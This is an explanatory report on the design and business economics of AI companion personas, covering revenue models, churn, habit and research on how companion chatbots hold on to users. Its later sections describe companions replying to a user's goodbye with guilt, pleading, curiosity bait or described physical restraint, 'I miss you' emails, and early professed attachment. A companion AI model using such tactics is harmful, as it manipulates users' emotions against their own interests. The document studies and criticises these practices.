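# Product lifecycle incentives and the design of AI companion personas

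## What an AI companion persona is and how it is sold

An AI companion is a conversational program that a person returns to for company, as a friend, confidant, mentor or romantic partner. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user an animated character to befriend. Character.AI hosts millions of characters that its users have written. Other people use a general assistant as a companion, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI markets mainly for practical tasks. In each case the user comes to know one stable character, the companion persona, which has its own manner and usually some memory of earlier conversations. The persona is also a product, and the company that runs it can adjust its behavior, move it to a newer model, raise its price or switch it off.

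### Two definitions

The broadest definition, in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), covers any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended and whatever else the person uses it for. The bond has to seem caring to the human, but the definition doesn't depend on what, if anything, the system gets from it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition to choose which apps to test, covering those marketed as companions, with app-store descriptions that offer a romantic partner, a mentor or a "Virtual Wife".

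American lawmakers have settled somewhere between the two. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), California's law of October 2025 covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's law covers systems that remember the user across sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Both laws define these systems by function, but exempt those marketed for efficiency or technical help.

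Replika is marketed as a companion and functions as one. ChatGPT is not marketed as a companion, but it functions as one for some of its users. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 101 heavy users of each product, defined as people who had used it for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Respondents ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might play, with 16 as the top rank. "Friend" averaged 13.0 among Replika users and 7.2 among ChatGPT users, while "assistant" averaged 10.0 and 14.2 respectively. "Advisor" ranked high in both groups. Marketing therefore predicts typical use fairly well, though Replika users also wanted help with tasks and some ChatGPT users wanted a friend.

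Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the question asked. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey from May 2026, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". This category is very wide because it includes anyone who had used a language model to amuse themselves. Of the people in it, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. Only 20% had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. The 31% who considered their chatbot a friend, about 8% of American adults online, may be a better guide.

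The functional definition covers everyone a change to a persona could affect. Most of the available revenue figures are based on the marketing definition.

### The parts of a persona

A user meets a persona as a single character, but several components produce it together, and different people control them.

| Part | Who controls it | Can a user copy it? | What changes if it alone is altered |
|---|---|---|---|
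| Base model: the trained network that generates the words | The model's developer, often a different company from the one selling the companion | Only if the developer publishes the model and the user has the hardware to run it | The name and history stay; phrasing, warmth and judgement shift |
| Instructions: the character description and rules of behaviour | The provider writes a hidden portion; the user often writes the rest | Yes, for the portion the user wrote | Role, tone and backstory shift; underlying ability stays |
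| Stored memory | The provider's software decides what to keep; users can sometimes edit it | In part, as chat logs or exported summaries | The manner stays; shared history goes missing or comes back wrong |
| Voice and interface | The provider, with options for the user to pick from | Hardly at all | The words stay; the sense of a presence shifts |
| Safety filters | The provider, within the law | No, though a user who runs a model privately can do without them | Some subjects disappear, and some replies fall out of character |

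The division is clearest in open-source systems. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected twelve of them, including both companions and assistants, and found that much of what a user takes for personality comes from settings that conversation does not reveal. For example, an assistant called GAIA records what the user has said and deliberately leaves out its own guesses, while a companion called Miru stores the model's impressions of the user, including emotional triggers, without the user ever confirming them. Commercial providers do not publish their code, so the table's description of Replika and Character.AI is partly inferred from systems like these.

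Feng and colleagues also distinguish limits enforced by code from limits written as instructions to the model. The program behind a companion called N.E.K.O blocks it from messaging the user after a goodbye. GAIA relies on an instruction not to repeat an offer the user has declined, which works only as long as the model follows it. Two personas can therefore appear equally considerate even when only one has a limit enforced by code.

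The last column of the table is slightly idealised, because the parts depend on each other. A new base model may read an old memory store badly even if the store is unchanged. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) therefore advises developers to treat an upgrade as a memory migration by testing the new model on the old records, rebuilding the search index completely, and keeping the original history where policy allows.

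Users disagree about which part of the product is the companion. Some treat the language model as a medium through which the companion communicates, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes them saving character descriptions, chat logs and memory snapshots so that the same companion can appear elsewhere. Others consider the base model essential. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown fond of, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) said that without that model the companion was "not Rui".

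Some people build most of a companion themselves. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions on general-purpose models, six of whom had never programmed before. One of them deleted much of her character instructions after the companion generated a complaint that they read like a manual. But people who build their own companions still depend on suppliers. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) follows Chinese users who tried to rebuild companions they had lost during a change in national AI rules. Those who rented access to a model relied on its provider. Running a model at home requires equipment and upkeep, and one user who was advised to do this replied that they did not have a computer.

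### From launch to end of service

Launching a persona can take little time or effort. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that Noé Campo, a developer in Paris, built a companion site called Seewa AI in three weeks. On Character.AI, users write the characters themselves and have created more than eighteen million, according to Rijo.

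The next stage is onboarding, the first session, in which the user meets or creates the character. Rauh and colleagues recorded scripted walk-throughs of five popular companion apps in late 2025. Replika opens with a long survey about the user's wishes and mental health, then creates a single, highly customisable companion. Nomi asks for free-text descriptions. HiWaifu and Linky skip this step and take the user to a marketplace of ready-made characters.

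Rauh and colleagues found characters professing a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. Replika, Linky and Paradot score the relationship in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Users' own attachment varies more. Asked how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters, 24% of companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey said a lot and 36% said not at all.

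When a provider updates a persona, it changes one or more parts but keeps the name. Providers announce some changes and give them a version number, but users can only suspect others. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community in which 22% of the discussions about models concerned a personality that seemed to drift although the version had not changed.

Replacement goes further, because the provider moves the user to a different model or character. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Manoli and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to complaints by bringing GPT-4o back for a time and trying to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes how OpenAI later retired GPT-4o and moved its users to newer models.

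End of service is the point at which a provider stops running a persona or the model behind it. One can end without the other. When GPT-4o reached its end of service, its users' accounts, saved instructions and chat histories carried on under a successor. When a whole app closes, everything on the provider's computers may be lost at once. Knox and colleagues list exposure to such closures among the potentially harmful traits of companions. Larger firms face this risk too. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in 2026.

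### What users pay for

The simplest source of income is the subscription, a fixed monthly or yearly payment for access. Replika and Kindroid both sell subscriptions. Eom and colleagues note that the paid tiers of such products add enhanced memory, unlimited messages or sexual content. They argue that customers are buying continuity, since they must keep paying to keep access to the relationship.

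Most apps are free to use but charge for some features. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day, then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. A visitor can choose every physical trait of a new character for free and is asked to pay only after clicking "create". Rijo cites an estimate from the ad-quality firm Deepsee.io that less than 5% of users of these services subscribe.

In-app purchases are one-off payments, usually through a currency that exists only inside the app. Linky users, for example, can spend theirs on a game that draws cards of varying rarity at random. Rauh and colleagues found such currencies in all five apps they tested. They warn that these currencies obscure how much real money users have spent and tend to leave them with a small balance, which gives them a reason to return.

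Advertising lets companies earn money from users who don't pay. Every time a user opens a chat, HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement that they cannot skip. A newer practice is to place advertisements inside the conversation, and in April 2025 the start-up Kontext raised $10 million to do this. These advertisements are still the smaller part of the business. Rijo cites a forecast that more than 80% of American AI advertising in 2026 will run beside AI content and outside the chat window.

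A provider can also charge for the choice of base model. Character.AI's paid tier costs $9.99 a month and includes newer models, better memory, faster replies and ad-free chats. A provider can likewise charge customers who want to keep an older model that it would otherwise retire.

### Users and revenue

Companion apps made $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. This is the best current revenue figure, and it comes from *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026), an analysis for the market-data firm Sensor Tower. DigitalToday, a Korean news outlet, used the same firm's data to report that revenue had risen about 30% in one quarter, faster than for any other kind of generative AI app. Two American apps, PolyBuzz and Chai, earned the most, followed by the Korean app Zeta.

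Companion apps took in only about 8% of the $1.9 billion that all generative AI apps made on mobile in that quarter. The companion figure covers purchases made through phone apps, so it leaves out payments on companion websites. It also leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions that people keep mainly for one persona, because those count as assistant revenue.

Other estimates vary so widely that they cannot be measuring the same thing. The data firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps with revenue in mid-2025 and expected them to earn over $120 million worldwide that year, according to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the 2024 revenue of the United Kingdom's companion sector alone at about £1.3 billion, a figure that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism repeats. Website income could explain some of the gap, but the British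 estimate presumably also uses a much broader definition of the sector. The mobile figures are easier to interpret.

User counts have the same problem. Character.AI had over twenty million monthly users in the spring of 2026, according to Rijo. Replika had passed thirty million users by August 2024, but that total is not a count of active users. ChatGPT's mobile app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower. If only one in fifty of those users treated ChatGPT as a companion, that group would be about as large as Character.AI's whole audience.

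### Engaging, durable, replaceable

Anyone who sells a persona has to decide, on purpose or by default, how engaging, durable and replaceable it will be. How engaging it is depends on how much time, attention and feeling it draws from the user, and how strongly its design pulls the user back. It is durable to the extent that it stays available and recognisably the same, and a change to any of its parts can end that. It is replaceable to the extent that another persona can easily take its place, which may differ for the provider and the user. A provider can swap in a successor overnight, while a user who wants to move the old character to a rival may find that only part of it can be copied. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee another. For example, a free character on an advertising-funded app could hold someone's attention for hours every night and be gone within the year.

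## Engagement and what each revenue model pays for

People in the industry use "engagement" for at least four quantities: the time someone spends with a product, whether they renew a subscription, how much money they spend, and how much good the product does them. A revenue model rewards only some of these, and for any two of them, one can rise without the other.

The time people spend on a product is a poor guide to how much they pay, whether they renew, and how much time they would choose in advance to spend on it. HereHaven, a companion site that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism covered, gives everyone unlimited free messages, so a user can chat all night without paying. People also renew things they don't use. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, found that newspaper readers whose trial had rolled over into a paid subscription hardly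 opened the site. And people can spend longer on a product than they would choose to in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate that participants in their experiment would have used social media 31% less without self-control problems.

Renewal rates, spending and user benefit also do not always rise together. According to RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026), AI apps earn more per paying customer over a year than other apps do ($30.16 against $21.37 at the median), although fewer of their subscriptions last the year. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) found that 80% of gym members on a full-price monthly contract would have saved money by paying per visit, yet they kept renewing. Social media platforms charge their users nothing, but estimates that Allcott and colleagues cite put a single platform's value to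 its American users at $50 billion a year or more.

### What a subscriber is worth

A company that charges a flat fee wants to know its customer lifetime value, the profit it can expect from one customer over the whole time the customer stays. Let m be the monthly margin, meaning the fee minus the cost of serving the customer, and let c be churn, the share of subscribers who leave each month. A new subscriber pays for the first month, pays for the second with probability 1 − c, for the third with probability (1 − c)², and so on. The expected total is

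m + m(1 − c) + m(1 − c)² + … = m / c.

A companion might charge $10 a month, cost $4 a month per subscriber to run, and lose 10% of its subscribers each month. The margin is then $6 a month, and a subscriber is worth $60. If the company makes the persona chattier and users send more messages, the serving cost might rise to $5, which reduces the margin to $5. If monthly churn then drops to 8%, a subscriber is worth $62.50 and the company gains from the change. If churn drops only to 9%, a subscriber is worth about $55.60 and the company loses money. To break even, the company has to cut churn by a sixth, to 8.33%, because its margin has fallen by a sixth.

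Under a flat fee with a cost per message, more chatting can raise profit only by keeping people subscribed, and the heaviest users can lose the company money. On OpenCharacter, another platform the Bureau covered, the average user spent about half an hour a day and the top 1% spent three to four hours. If the $4 in the example covered an average user and costs rose in proportion to time, someone in that top 1% would cost $24 to $32 a month to serve on a $10 fee. This is also why developers limit free users. Noé Campo, whose Seewa AI stops them at ten messages a day, told the Bureau that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible".

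The formula also favors cheap ways of keeping users. Campo built a system that emails users who have been silent for several days, saying something like "I miss you" and asking about their last conversation. An email costs next to nothing, so almost any drop in churn it causes is profitable.

The formula counts next year's dollar as equal to today's, leaves out the cost of attracting the customer, and assumes constant churn. The last assumption is wrong for apps. In RevenueCat's data, 53–61% of monthly subscriptions typically survive the first renewal, while 73–82% of those that reach the third renewal survive it. Companies therefore have the most to gain from retaining customers in the first month or two, which may be one reason characters profess a connection so early.

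### When time itself earns money

With advertising, an extra hour of chat adds to profit instead of reducing it, provided the hour brings in more from advertisers than it costs to generate. This is true whether or not the user is glad of the hour afterwards. In-app purchases work in a similar way. A company that sells message credits is selling time directly, and one that sells gifts or card draws needs the user to be present when the offer appears. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, told the Bureau that the impetus in the business was to "just maximise engagement", which fits companies that earn more from each hour of use much better than companies that charge by the month.

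OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could remove the ads by upgrading to a paid plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). Free messages without ads cost OpenAI money, so it offered fewer of them. By the end of August, its ad business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

| Revenue model | What brings in money | What one more hour of chat does to profit | The ideal customer |
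|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The next renewal | Lowers it, unless the hour makes renewal likelier | Pays every month and chats little |
| Free tier with paid upgrade | The upgrade | Lowers it until the user upgrades | Reaches the limit quickly and pays |
| Advertising | Each ad shown | Raises it if the ads earn more than the model costs | Stays for hours and tolerates ads |
| In-app purchases | Each purchase | Usually raises it, by giving another occasion to buy | Buys often and on impulse |
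| One-off "lifetime" plan | The sale | Lowers it | Pays once and drifts away |

Many companies combine revenue models and so have the incentives of each. About a third of the AI apps in RevenueCat's data sell lifetime plans or one-off purchases alongside a subscription.

### Two models of the choice

In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model how a chatbot company should choose between advertising and subscription. In their model, the company decides whether to show an ad each time a non-paying user sends a query. Showing an ad earns money immediately, while leaving it out improves the user's experience, which makes them more likely to return and eventually subscribe. Repeated ads drive users away, but also push some to subscribe.

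The best policy is to show an ad only when its immediate revenue exceeds the future value it puts at risk. This cutoff shifts towards ad-free replies when users are more sensitive to ads or when rivals improve. For users on the verge of subscribing, it also shifts that way when free replies cost more to generate. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing ads brought in more revenue early on, but then slowed subscriptions and shrank the user base.

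Zhang and colleagues value a subscriber at (price − serving cost) / (1 − β), where β is the weight the company gives to money received one period later. This is the lifetime value formula with discounting in place of churn, because they assume in their main model that subscribers never leave. They relax this assumption in an appendix, but it is a large one for companions. They also assume that each query is independent of the last, which suits a search engine better than a relationship. Their most reassuring result, that competition reduces advertising, depends on users being able to switch to a rival at any moment, but a user with a year of shared history would lose a lot by switching.

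Ji and colleagues study a single company with no rivals, which designs a whole menu of plans. Each plan has a quality q, an advertising load α between 0 and 1, and a price T. A customer who values quality at θ gets

θq(1 − δα) − T,

where δ is the share of the quality that a full load of ads destroys. Better replies cost more to produce, but they also make the ads more valuable, for instance through better matching. The most profitable menu gives a full load of ads to the customers who value quality least, a lighter load to the middle and none to the top.

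When a company sells advertising as well as subscriptions, some people at the bottom of the market gain a useful service that nobody would otherwise have offered them. Other customers lose because mid-tier plans get worse, and the company can charge premium customers more for the same ad-free service now that their alternative is poorer. In some settings, consumers as a group do better with a moderate limit on advertising than with no limit or a ban.

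This is a useful warning that what happens on the free tier can also affect a companion's paying users. But in the model, customers choose a plan once, knowing what it is worth to them, and the company doesn't change the plans it has posted. The model leaves out attachment and habit. Neither model includes the company's choice of how strongly to encourage another hour of chat, which may be the most important decision for a companion.

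### Paying without using

A flat fee is most profitable when the customer pays but stays away, which often happens at gyms. DellaVigna and Malmendier matched the contracts of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs with records of each visit. Members who paid more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average and paid over $17 a visit, though a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. When asked, members predicted they would come 9.5 times a month. Those who eventually cancelled did so 2.31 full months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier favor the explanation that people are overconfident about both how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel.

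Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment card replacements to estimate what attentive subscribers would do. When a card expires or goes missing, the subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details, so doing nothing no longer renews the subscription. In card records for ten American subscription services, cancellations jumped in the months when cards were replaced. Einav and colleagues estimate that subscribers make an active choice in only about 18% of other months. They estimate that this raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average compared with full attention, with a range from 14% to more than 200% depending on the service. If subscribers fail to cancel because it is a bother, and not because they forget, the estimated average is 120%.

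Those estimates cover only people who had already signed up. Miller and colleagues studied 1.4 million readers who had reached a European newspaper's paywall. They offered some readers a trial that renewed automatically and others a trial that ended by itself. Automatic renewal cut sign-ups by 35%, and over twenty months it left the newspaper with 23% fewer subscribers in total. Many readers were inert. Full-price subscribers who wanted to cancel had an 85% chance each month of failing to do so. But most inert readers, an estimated 83–92%, knew this about themselves and avoided signing up. A company that looked only at its existing subscribers would see the extra revenue from automatic renewal but not the readers it had put off.

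### How long AI subscriptions last

RevenueCat sells subscription software to app developers, and its report covers more than 115,000 apps that use the software. At the median, 21.1% of annual plans for AI apps renewed after twelve months, compared with 30.7% for other apps. For monthly plans, which had to renew twelve times to count as retained, the figures were 6.1% and 9.5%. Average churn of about 21% a month would result in 6.1% retention, and at that rate the $60 subscriber in the earlier example is worth about $29.

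Annual plans lapse about 14% more often for AI apps than for other apps (78.9% against 69.3%). RevenueCat's headline is that AI apps "churn 30% faster", but the 30% matches the gap in the share of customers who stay. The company also sells tools for tracking retention, so it has some interest in presenting retention as a problem.

More importantly, "AI app" covers everything from chatbots to photo editors, with no separate figure for companions. In a follow-up on 3,519 AI apps, RevenueCat found that the best-retaining 30% kept 30.7% of their annual plans, the same share as the typical non-AI app, while the worst 30% kept 8.2%. Much of the difference arose at the first renewal. On monthly plans, 57.9% of subscribers to the best-retaining apps renewed the first time, compared with 30.2% for the worst. RevenueCat suggests that many people subscribe for one impressive result, such as a professional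 headshot, and then have no reason to return. A companion gives people a reason to return, so it may well retain subscribers better than the average AI app.

The figures also suggest that app companies can gain only so much from inertia. If every subscriber wanted to leave and had the newspaper readers' 85% monthly chance of failing to cancel, about 14% would still be paying after twelve renewals. Retention for monthly AI subscriptions is well below that, even counting subscribers who want to stay. Failed payments explain some of the losses, but app users evidently cancel faster than the newspaper's readers did.

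Inertia may still keep some subscribers paying for an extra month or two. RevenueCat reports an "active renewal rate" of 39.2% for monthly plans across all apps. It defines this as the share of renewals by people who had used the app in the second half of the billing period. By that definition, about six in ten monthly renewals come from people who had not opened the app for about two weeks. In its commentary, RevenueCat instead treats the figure as an ordinary renewal rate, which is hard to accept because that interpretation would put yearly renewals at 83%, far above the rates elsewhere in the report.

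### Habit and self-control

People who use a companion for hours every day pose the opposite problem. Economists divide addiction into habit formation, where using something today makes a person use it more later, and a self-control problem, where a person uses it more than they planned to. Habit formation can be harmless or even good, since it may reflect learning or an investment that brings later benefits, but when combined with a self-control problem, it makes the overuse grow.

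In 2020, Allcott and colleagues measured habit and self-control problems separately in about 2,000 American adults. To test for habit, they paid people in one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. To test for self-control problems, they gave people a tool for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and social media use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which makes sense only if they expected to exceed their planned use without it.

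The 31% estimate comes from an economic model that uses both results, and it averages over very different people. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The volunteers also had help choosing their limits, so an ordinary settings menu would probably have a smaller effect. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the first account of the experiment, reports that people paid little attention to habit formation and were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

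Companion use very probably involves habit formation, at least where the persona has a memory. Each conversation gives the persona more to draw on, which makes later conversations better. Use is therefore partly an investment, and the habit would form even if no user regretted the time spent.

The evidence for self-control problems is weaker and comes mostly from users' own accounts. A 2025 Autonomy Institute survey, which the Bureau cites, found that 17% of British people aged 18 to 24 had felt dependent on an AI companion. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal and Bogucka, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and inferred each companion's role from the text. Companions acting as a coach or guardian were associated with practical benefits such as personal growth, but also with more signs of addiction, including disrupted daily life and damage to offline relationships. People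 who post on Reddit about their companions are hardly typical users, and a post cannot show whether the companion caused the disruption. Still, the finding fits the social media evidence that a product can help someone and also take up too much of their time.

The answer may also differ across chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) separates escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", and argues that each may need a different remedy. A test like the one for social media, offering voluntary limits on a companion app, would show how many users want to cut down. Until someone runs it, applying the 31% to companions would be a guess.

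### Whether subscriptions align the firm with the user

The usual argument for subscriptions is that the user pays, so the company profits by serving the user. This holds only if the fee is the company's main source of income. That is true of most AI apps on phones, two thirds of which sell only subscriptions. It is less true of a companion that also sells virtual currency, or of ChatGPT now that it carries ads.

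The argument for a flat fee also requires that it remove the reward for wasting users' time, and this is the strongest part of the argument. An advertising business earns money from an hour that the user regrets, while a subscription business loses money on it unless the hour makes the user less likely to cancel. That exception could be large for companions, because long conversations may deepen attachment.

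Another assumption is that people renew because the product is good for them. The gym and payment card studies are evidence against this. The newspaper experiment and the short lives of AI subscriptions support it, since they show that most people either foresee that they could end up paying for a subscription they no longer want or cancel fairly soon. But both concern people who have stopped wanting the product. They have little bearing on someone who uses a companion every night, wishes they didn't, and renews, and they don't cover someone who pays mainly for fear of losing the persona.

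The weakest premise is that serving the user well is the company's best way to win a renewal. By the lifetime value formula, a company should look for whatever reduces churn most per dollar of margin. A better base model may reduce churn but costs more per message, while a persona that pleads with the user not to leave can run on the company's existing model.

Some benefits to users even raise churn. A contributor to RevenueCat's report says that people cancel dating apps when they find a partner and come back when the relationship ends. A companion that helped a lonely user make friends might lose that user's $10-a-month subscription in the same way.

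## How companions hold on to users

Some companion designs keep users by serving them well. If a persona remembers that the user's sister was having an operation and asks how it went, the user has a reason to come back. Other designs keep users in a conversation they have already decided to end, and researchers have begun to call these designs manipulative.

### Where warmth ends and manipulation begins

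Rauh and colleagues use an established definition of a "dark pattern" as an interface that alters people's choices or the information they get in a way that benefits the designer and harms the user, whatever the designer intended. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, define a narrower class, "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit the human impulse to build and maintain relationships. Both definitions depend on who gains, which is hard to observe because someone reading a transcript usually can't tell whether an extra ten minutes of conversation did the user any good.

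It is easier to ask how a message works. On this approach, a message manipulates someone if it changes what they do through a false belief, or through an emotion irrelevant to whether the choice is good for them, and if they would object on learning how it worked. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect. "You wanted to post that form before five" is still a good reason to leave even when the user knows that the app sends reminders automatically. Warmth is a manner of speaking and need not be meant to influence a choice. Product quality keeps people because they enjoy the product or benefit from it. This definition, like that of a dark pattern, doesn't require anyone to have planned the effect. Its weakness is that it doesn't count a companion's pleading as manipulation if the user has come to want it.

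When a companion tells a user it missed them, it is hard to tell warmth from manipulation. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed logged back in to Replika after several years to look up old chats for their study, and the companion said it had missed her. This was almost certainly false, but she had returned for her own reasons and the companion asked nothing of her, so it was closer to warmth. Seewa AI's "I miss you" email, by contrast, works by suggesting to people who have stopped chatting that someone is waiting for them. That is manipulation, unless the recipient takes it as part of a story they enjoy, as a user who has written a character as a sailor's lonely wife presumably would.

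### What happens at goodbye

The best evidence on such messages comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since an app can respond only to departures it can detect. They searched real conversations for sixty farewell phrases, which appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of 20,810 on Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of 2,198 from an earlier experiment on loneliness. The rate passed 50% among the longest conversations. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye, though a longer conversation also offers more chances for one of the phrases to appear.

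They then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two coders sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The table shows the audit alongside two of the later experiments, which tested five of the tactics.

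| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after goodbye (average) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.2 | 46 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.5 | 60 |
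| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The share of replies that used at least one tactic was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish. The widely quoted 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31.2%. The working paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts. Later accounts use approximate versions of the 37.4% figure. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports "more than 37 percent", and the abstract of a talk by De Freitas, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives "over one-third".

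The audit did not compare the apps' replies with how people respond to a goodbye. Hosts say "leaving already?" to their guests, and hardly anyone minds. But even without the premature-exit replies, the audit would still have flagged about a quarter of the replies from the five apps.

Responsibility for the replies is also unclear. A Character.AI character who grabs the user's arm may be acting as the character's author intended. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, training or optimization for engagement. An app's revenue model doesn't predict its rate well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time, and their rates were the two highest and the lowest of the five apps.

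Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. None of its 200 replies used these tactics, which makes it unlikely that its true rate in such short conversations is above 2%, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. Why Flourish's app didn't use them is much less clear. Flourish offers a single wellness companion and no marketplace of role-play characters, and at the time it sold no premium add-ons and showed no ads. Any of these differences, rather than the company's legal form, could explain the result. Separating these explanations would require comparing several benefit corporations with ordinary companies that sell similar products.

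### Whether the tactics work

In the first of three experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion that De Freitas and colleagues had built on GPT-4. They then received a pop-up instruction to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

All five tactics kept people longer. After a neutral farewell, participants stayed for 16 seconds on average. When Jessie replied that there was one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.23. The headline claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "up to 14×" refers to this increase in messages, from a base so low that most people must have sent none. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds, and pleading added 26.

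Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained the reply made them feel. Curiosity statistically explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, as one would expect if they were sending short rebukes. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of the effects. The coders then read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening when the chatbot, Jessie, described grabbing them by the arm.

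The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work, because De Freitas and colleagues randomized the replies but not the emotions, which people reported afterwards. Their second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence about enjoyment. Compared with a neutral farewell, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but hardly changed enjoyment. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. According to the talk abstract, people who perceive manipulative intent are less susceptible to the curiosity effect.

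The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and they had first talked to the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find a plea to stay much harder to refuse, or might have learned to ignore it.

### What the tactics cost the company

In the final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company, "Companiona", and saw a goodbye followed by one of the replies. Restraint and emotional neglect drew the worst reactions, raising the stated intention to quit from 46 to 74 and 70 respectively (see table). Ratings of the company's legal liability rose from 58 to about 76 for both, and agreement that someone should sue the company roughly doubled, though it stayed below 40. Pressure to respond also made people more willing to quit and to warn others. Premature exit raised only perceived liability,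 and by a smaller amount.

The "one more thing" reply, the most effective tactic in the first experiment, did not detectably raise any of these measures in the last one. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell but were no more inclined to quit.

Whether the other tactics cost a company enough to deter it depends on how it earns money. Under a flat fee, a tactic that drives away even a few subscribers loses money. Suppose instead that a company sells advertising and its profit rises in proportion to chat time. Pleading lengthened a fifteen-minute conversation by about 3%, and by the lifetime value formula, a rise in monthly churn from 10% to 10.3% would cancel that gain. The actual break-even churn rate is lower, because people say goodbye in only a minority of conversations.

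By this calculation, even a mild backlash should make pleading unprofitable, but the company has to notice the backlash. Detecting a rise in churn from 10% to 10.3% takes a test with roughly 160,000 users in each group, while extra minutes show up in the usage figures the same day. The three tactics that raised people's intention to quit made up about half of those the coders found in the audit. Either the companies had not measured the backlash, or it was smaller in practice than people's answers suggest, or nobody had chosen the replies.

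People's answers may not predict their behavior well. They were judging a single message from an invented company, with no relationship to lose, and it is easier to say you would quit an app than to quit it. Their views on liability are also those of laypeople, while a company's legal exposure depends on courts and newer laws against such tactics.

### Companions on the payment screen

Companion apps also try to hold on to users at times other than goodbyes. Rauh and colleagues recorded 276 dark patterns in their walk-throughs of five companion apps. Many are familiar from other phone apps, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. Linky gives out its daily reward of in-app currency on the subscription screen, so users who want it see the prices every day.

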